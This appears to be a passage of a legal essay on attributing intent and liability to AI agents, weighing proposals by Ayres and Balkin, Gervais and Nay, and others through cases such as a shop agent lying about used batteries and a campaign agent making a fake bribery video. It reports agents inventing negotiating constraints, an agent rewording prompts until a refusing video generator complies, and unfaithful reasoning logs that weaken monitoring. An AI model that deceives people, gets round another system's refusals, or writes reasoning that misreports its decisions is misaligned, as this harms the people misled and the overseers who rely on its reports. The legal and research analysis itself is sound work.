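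Ayres and Balkin suggest two techniques that the law already uses on people. The first is to ascribe intent. In the law of intentional injuries, a person who knows that an act is substantially certain to cause a result counts as having intended that result, even if they didn't want it. For AI programs, Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

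The second technique is to impose a standard of conduct and ignore state of mind, as negligence law does. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, a court would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, as it does for trustees, an AI system doing the same job would be held to that standard.

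The second technique gives the laptop buyers a workable claim. The shop pressed its agent to keep refunds down and read none of the chats, so a court would ask whether a reasonable shop would have checked them.

The first technique, presuming intent, is harder to defend. "Foreseeable" is a much lower standard than "substantially certain", and a false answer about a battery foreseeably misleads the buyer whether the agent lied or misread the stock records. The presumption would therefore treat honest errors as intended deceptions. Courts don't treat human sales assistants' errors that way. The two techniques can also produce different results. If the agent's presumed intent passes to the shop, the shop has committed fraud even if it took every sensible precaution, but under the second technique it would not be liable. Ayres and Balkin would ascribe intentions to programs only "where necessary",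 and their own examples rely mainly on reasonable care.

They cite a bill, introduced by Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner in December 2023, that would have written something like the second technique into securities law. It would have replaced the scienter requirement with strict liability, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. If a firm's trading agent had taught itself to manipulate the stock market with decoy orders like Coscia's, the case would have depended on whether the firm had taken reasonable precautions, and a regulator would not have needed a witness to testify about the firm's intent.

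### Libel without a journalist

Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because a model does not research a subject before writing about it. They treat the model as a product that may have a defective design. The designer would have to choose training data carefully, filter and test the output, fix problems as they appear, and warn users when the model is especially likely to defame someone. A warning would not excuse careless design, so the disclaimers that helped OpenAI against Walters would count for less.

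A person who writes a prompt does have intentions, so ordinary libel law would apply to that person, with two adjustments. Asking for damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would count as actual malice. Anyone who publishes the output would also have to take reasonable steps to verify it, at least until models hallucinate rarely enough that people can reasonably rely on them.

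The product approach also applies when one AI system prompts another, as the campaign's agent prompted the video generator. The rival in the bribery video could then win by proving careless design, although a mayoral candidate suing a human publisher would have to prove actual malice. This would be a large change to libel law, and the Georgia court did not make it in Walters's case.

Ayres and Balkin justify the change by arguing that subjective standards, like the one in *Counterman*, exist to protect human liberty. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit can't deter it from speaking. But lawsuits can still make the company that pays for them too cautious.

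Their answer concerns the public's right to receive information. They argue that the First Amendment generally protects speech equally whether a court starts from the speaker's rights or the listener's. A publisher who defames someone with actual malice is liable even if readers wanted the story. But this argument also seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if the protection is the same, people who read AI output could claim the benefit of the actual malice rule too. A better answer is that a reasonable care standard leaves room for error, since a developer that took sensible precautions would not be liable for falsehoods that occurred anyway.

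### Intent as something the law assigns

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take the second approach. They argue that courts infer intent from conduct, impute it, and sometimes make it up, so legal intent has never described someone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had looked serious. Contract statutes now bind companies to deals their software makes, even if no human reviewed the terms. Companies have no minds but can be guilty of crimes. Gervais and Nay think the useful question is whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular legal rule.

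They separate three layers of analysis:

- **Status** concerns whether an AI system is a legal person with rights. They think it should not be.
- **Attribution** concerns whose intent and responsibility the law recognises for a given purpose.
- **Governance** concerns how society manages the risk and compensates victims, through liability rules, regulation and insurance.

Gervais and Nay argue that the law can recognise an AI's intent without effectively making the AI a legal person, because attribution applies one doctrine at a time, gives the AI no rights, and always leaves a human being or company responsible.

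They support their case with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system in a test environment sabotaged with missing software, refused permissions, conflicting network ports and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never changed its objective, even when it gave up. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and it finished most often when all four kinds of sabotage were active, because it then abandoned its first approach entirely. Courts often treat this kind of persistence in a human defendant as evidence of purpose.

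The second experiment is closer to deception. Two agents, one for the buyer and one for the seller, negotiated a software licence a hundred times without a script and reached agreement every time. They consistently invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that misrepresentation is a predictable by-product of telling an agent to get a good deal.

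The first result shows less than Gervais and Nay suggest. An agent that keeps trying to build a server is doing what its user asked, which is little evidence that it would try to make someone believe something false. The second is more relevant, but human negotiators also bluff about budgets, and some of that bluffing is legal. Gervais and Nay also disclose that Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. They present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

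### Five factors and the bribery video

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The first, autonomy and initiative, is the gap between what the human asked for and what the system did. The gap is wide in the bribery case because the campaign asked for votes, and the agent chose the medium, the accusation and when to post.

Goal persistence has to be judged from the agent's logs, because a single video proves little. If the logs show that the video generator refused to depict the candidate and the agent reworded its request until the generator complied, that would be strong evidence of persistence. If the agent made the clip on its first attempt and moved on to scheduling leaflets, the evidence would be weak.

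The third factor is whether the system's design induces people to rely on it. Gervais and Nay mainly have in mind chatbots that simulate empathy or authority. Voters never talked to the campaign's agent, but they trusted the campaign's account and a generator built to produce realistic video, so the factor offers some support.

Under the fourth factor, opacity, a court could draw an unfavourable inference if the campaign controlled the agent but could not explain what the agent did. A campaign would therefore be worse off if it kept no logs. This is a sensible rule about proof, but it doesn't show what the agent was aiming at. The fifth factor, deployment context, doesn't show this either. It lowers the threshold in risky settings such as finance, health care and services for children, and a court could easily add elections.

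On balance, the factors favour treating the video as intentional. They don't establish an intent to deceive, since everything the agent did is also consistent with simply pursuing votes. A lawyer could establish that intent by pointing out that a video of an invented bribe wins votes mainly if people believe it, and that someone who chooses a means to an end normally intends the means too.

Gervais and Nay refuse to attribute intent to an AI system in criminal law, so the campaign would still not be guilty under the Texas statute. But attribution could matter a great deal in a libel suit, because a court might treat the agent's information that no bribe took place as the campaign's actual malice. The court would first have to overcome *Sullivan* and the rule that a program is not an agent in the legal sense.

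### A careful company with a lying agent

Both approaches would often make the same company pay. They differ when the company and its agent behaved differently.

Suppose the laptop shop tested its agent for weeks, had staff read a sample of chats every day and still missed the lie about the batteries. Under a standard of reasonable care, the shop owes the buyers nothing. If the court attributes the agent's intent to the shop, the shop owes them damages for fraud, just as an employer can be liable for a salesman's lies however well it supervised him. If a careless shop's agent instead gave buyers false information because it misread the records, the shop is liable for negligence, but the agent had no deceptive intent for a court to attribute to the shop.

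Attribution therefore protects victims better than reasonable care does against lies, but worse against mistakes. It also requires the court to tell lies from mistakes, which is difficult even in a laboratory. Gervais and Nay would still allow negligence claims, so a buyer could plead both attributed intent and negligence.

Gervais and Nay's own comparison with animals also favours the objective approach. Animals pursue goals and adapt to obstacles, but the law holds their keepers liable without attributing intent to the animal. Gervais and Nay respond that nobody engineers a dog, whereas a developer chooses an AI system's objectives. That is a good reason to examine the developer's choices, but a court can do so without finding intent in the machine.

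### Two ways to measure the machine

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using an AI system's characteristics as evidence of human fault. The system's goals serve as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for care. They would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved to trace how each contributed to the harm and to divide the blame. Their five case studies range from a car crash to algorithmic price-fixing, but none concerns a fraud or a fake video.

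The test for intent is what the developer or deployer built the system to achieve. Rewarding a model for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A goal such as maximising engagement whatever the consequences would suggest recklessness or negligence. El and Zou's models learned from simulated votes, which would probably also suggest recklessness or negligence.

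Mukherjee and Chang's test for foresight is too broad. They argue that a developer who trains a model on data that describes a risk cannot claim ignorance of it. Large language models learn from much of the public internet, which describes almost every known kind of fraud, so the test would make nearly every deception foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest using the system's own risk warnings, which is more practical. If the laptop agent's software had flagged its battery claims as possibly false and nobody had checked the warning, a buyer's lawyer would have specific evidence of carelessness.

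Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to put a number on how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores five things from 0 to 4: purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), which means acting without a prompt, temporal commitment (T), which means sticking to a plan, and coherence (C). The overall score is the average:

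FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

| Score | Level |
|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 to below 2.0 | 1 |
| 2.0 to below 3.0 | 2 |
| 3.0 to below 3.6 | 3 |
| 3.6 or more | 4 |

A higher level calls for more human oversight, and developers should keep a system at a level that suits its setting, such as 1 or 2. They score only one system, a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts, at about 3.0. They have not validated the test, and warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

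The average would mislead a court. An agent that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3, but an agent that cannot anticipate what viewers will believe can hardly intend to deceive them. The test also measures a system's general abilities, whereas a fraud case concerns a specific event. Chiappetta and Mahari designed the test for deciding how closely to supervise a system, and it suits that purpose better. But one safeguard they suggest, limiting how far ahead a system plans, could also make it worse at anticipating harm.

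### Law-Following AI: duties for the agent itself

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Their main concern is future agents as capable as human experts, especially in government. They write that if a knife could perceive a coming murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so, even though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that can read a statute and adjust its behaviour.

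The agent would not pay damages or go to prison. The law would require the people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents to make sure that the agents are designed to follow the law and to refuse illegal instructions, as a good employee would. A legislature could enforce this with negligence or strict liability after an agent breaks the law. It could also require tests before deployment, an approach O'Keefe and colleagues favour most for government roles that threaten life or liberty. They suggest that developers and deployers might have to compensate people for purely financial losses when their agents act unlawfully, which would help the laptop buyers.

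Many of the agent's duties would depend on a state of mind, and the proposal offers several ways to establish one. A court could adopt a rule that an AI "knows" any information it received while doing the task. It could read the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, or rely on research into the model's internal workings. It could also weigh all the evidence together, as juries do with people.

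The remaining option is to drop the mental element. The *Model Penal Code* makes it an offence to obtain property with a false or misleading written statement if the person knows the statement is false or is reckless about it. For an AI agent, it might be enough that the statement was false and that a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest calling this "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human offence.

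The laptop agent had the stock records, so it "knew" that the batteries were used. With the asterisk, whether it knew would not matter, because a reasonable person with the same records would not have called the batteries new. Ayres and Balkin also use an objective standard, but they apply it to the people behind the agent, while this one applies to the agent's own conduct. An agent could therefore break the law even if the shop using it had been careful.

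### What a reasoning log can prove

Most of these proposals are easier to apply if a court can read the agent's reasoning. If the campaign's agent wrote "voters will believe this" before making the video, a jury would probably find that persuasive. But the written reasoning may not show what produced the output.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises the evidence. In some experiments, researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt, and models frequently used it without mentioning it in their reasoning. In others, a model kept writing out its reasoning long after settling on an answer. Written reasoning tends to be more reliable when a model needs it to complete the task. A log might therefore be better evidence about a scheme with many steps, such as planning, making and publishing a fake video, than about a one-line lie about a battery.

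O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise caution about inferring innocence from a log that contains no guilty thoughts. An incriminating log deserves some caution too. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers test whether such logs represent the model's decision process before using them as evidence. If someone alters the reasoning and the answer stays the same, the log is weak evidence. A court could ask an expert to run this test on the campaign's agent if the developer had kept the same version of the model. Gervais and Nay would require companies to keep logs and version records, and would let courts draw unfavourable inferences against those that cannot reconstruct what happened. Without such a rule, using logs as evidence would give companies a reason to keep fewer of them.

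*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead describes a way to judge from an agent's behaviour, after the fact, whether it acted intentionally towards a particular outcome. The method gives the behaviour a score. A score above an upper threshold is evidence of intention, and a score below a lower one is evidence against it. If the score falls in between, the method generates variations on the scenario and averages the scores until the evidence is sufficient or the number of variations reaches a limit. For the bribery video, an expert might vary whether a truthful video would have won as many votes. If the agent faked a bribe only when the truth was less effective, it would be hard to call the fake a mistake. But real elections are much harder to simulate than the controlled settings where such calculations work best.

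The evidence may also get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Winter, who also co-wrote the law-following proposal, argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. This trend would hurt attribution more than it would hurt a standard of reasonable care, because a court can examine a shop's precautions without knowing why its agent lied.

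### Guilt without a guilty person

The most serious objection to machine intent is that it could convict people who did nothing wrong. Civil law already makes some people pay for fraud they did not know about. In *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), a couple renovated and sold a house in San Francisco, and the buyer won damages because they had not disclosed its defects. The wife had not known of her husband's fraud, but the US Supreme Court held that she could not cancel the debt in bankruptcy, because the statute covers money "obtained by" fraud without specifying whose.

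The Texas definition of a deepfake, "created with the intent to deceive", is also in the passive voice and doesn't name who acted, so a prosecutor could cite the case to argue that an agent's intent counts. But a person committed the San Francisco fraud, and the wife owed money rather than facing jail.

Gervais and Nay avoid the problem by keeping machine intent out of criminal law. They argue that punishment requires someone who can be blamed, and would prosecute people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems. As experiments like theirs accumulate, deployers will find it harder to deny that they knew the risk. They also suggest that a company's refusal to test its system could support a finding of wilful blindness, although the Supreme Court's test is stricter.

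Existing offences often require recklessness about a particular video or statement, so Gervais and Nay also propose new offences of endangerment, which would punish creating an unjustifiable risk before any harm occurs. Such an offence would require real fault and fit the bribery case well. But for political speech, it might fail for the same reason as California's election law, which a judge struck down partly because it did not require actual harm.

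Ayres and Balkin's approach is less likely to punish the blameless, since it requires at least unreasonable conduct. But if a court applied it to a crime such as wire fraud, a manager who was only careless could face prison. The approach would be better if they limited it to civil cases.

### What "fraud" would mean

The word "fraud" condemns dishonesty. If it also covered a shop that failed to read its chats, customers would learn less from it about the people they were dealing with, and a swindler could more easily pass as merely careless. Ayres and Balkin do not directly address this objection, because they defend subjective standards mainly as a protection for liberty, not as a way of marking blame. On their reasoning, a person who lies would still face the ordinary law, and the objective standard would apply only to the use of AI programs.

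Gervais and Nay share the concern where crime is involved, warning that stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far could damage the credibility of criminal law. They prefer civil liability or regulatory penalties for many harms from AI. Their approach still lets a civil court call a company's conduct intentional when nobody there intended it, which could hurt an honest shop's reputation as much as its finances.

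The asterisk in *Law-Following AI* is a better answer. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that policymakers should care more about whether agents make harmful false statements than about whether the agents are morally culpable. A separate offence with its own name would let the law act on those statements without accusing anyone of dishonesty. The laptop shop could be liable for a deceptive business practice, marked with the asterisk, from the first false claim about a battery. A manager who read the complaints and kept the agent running to keep the sales would face an ordinary charge of fraud.
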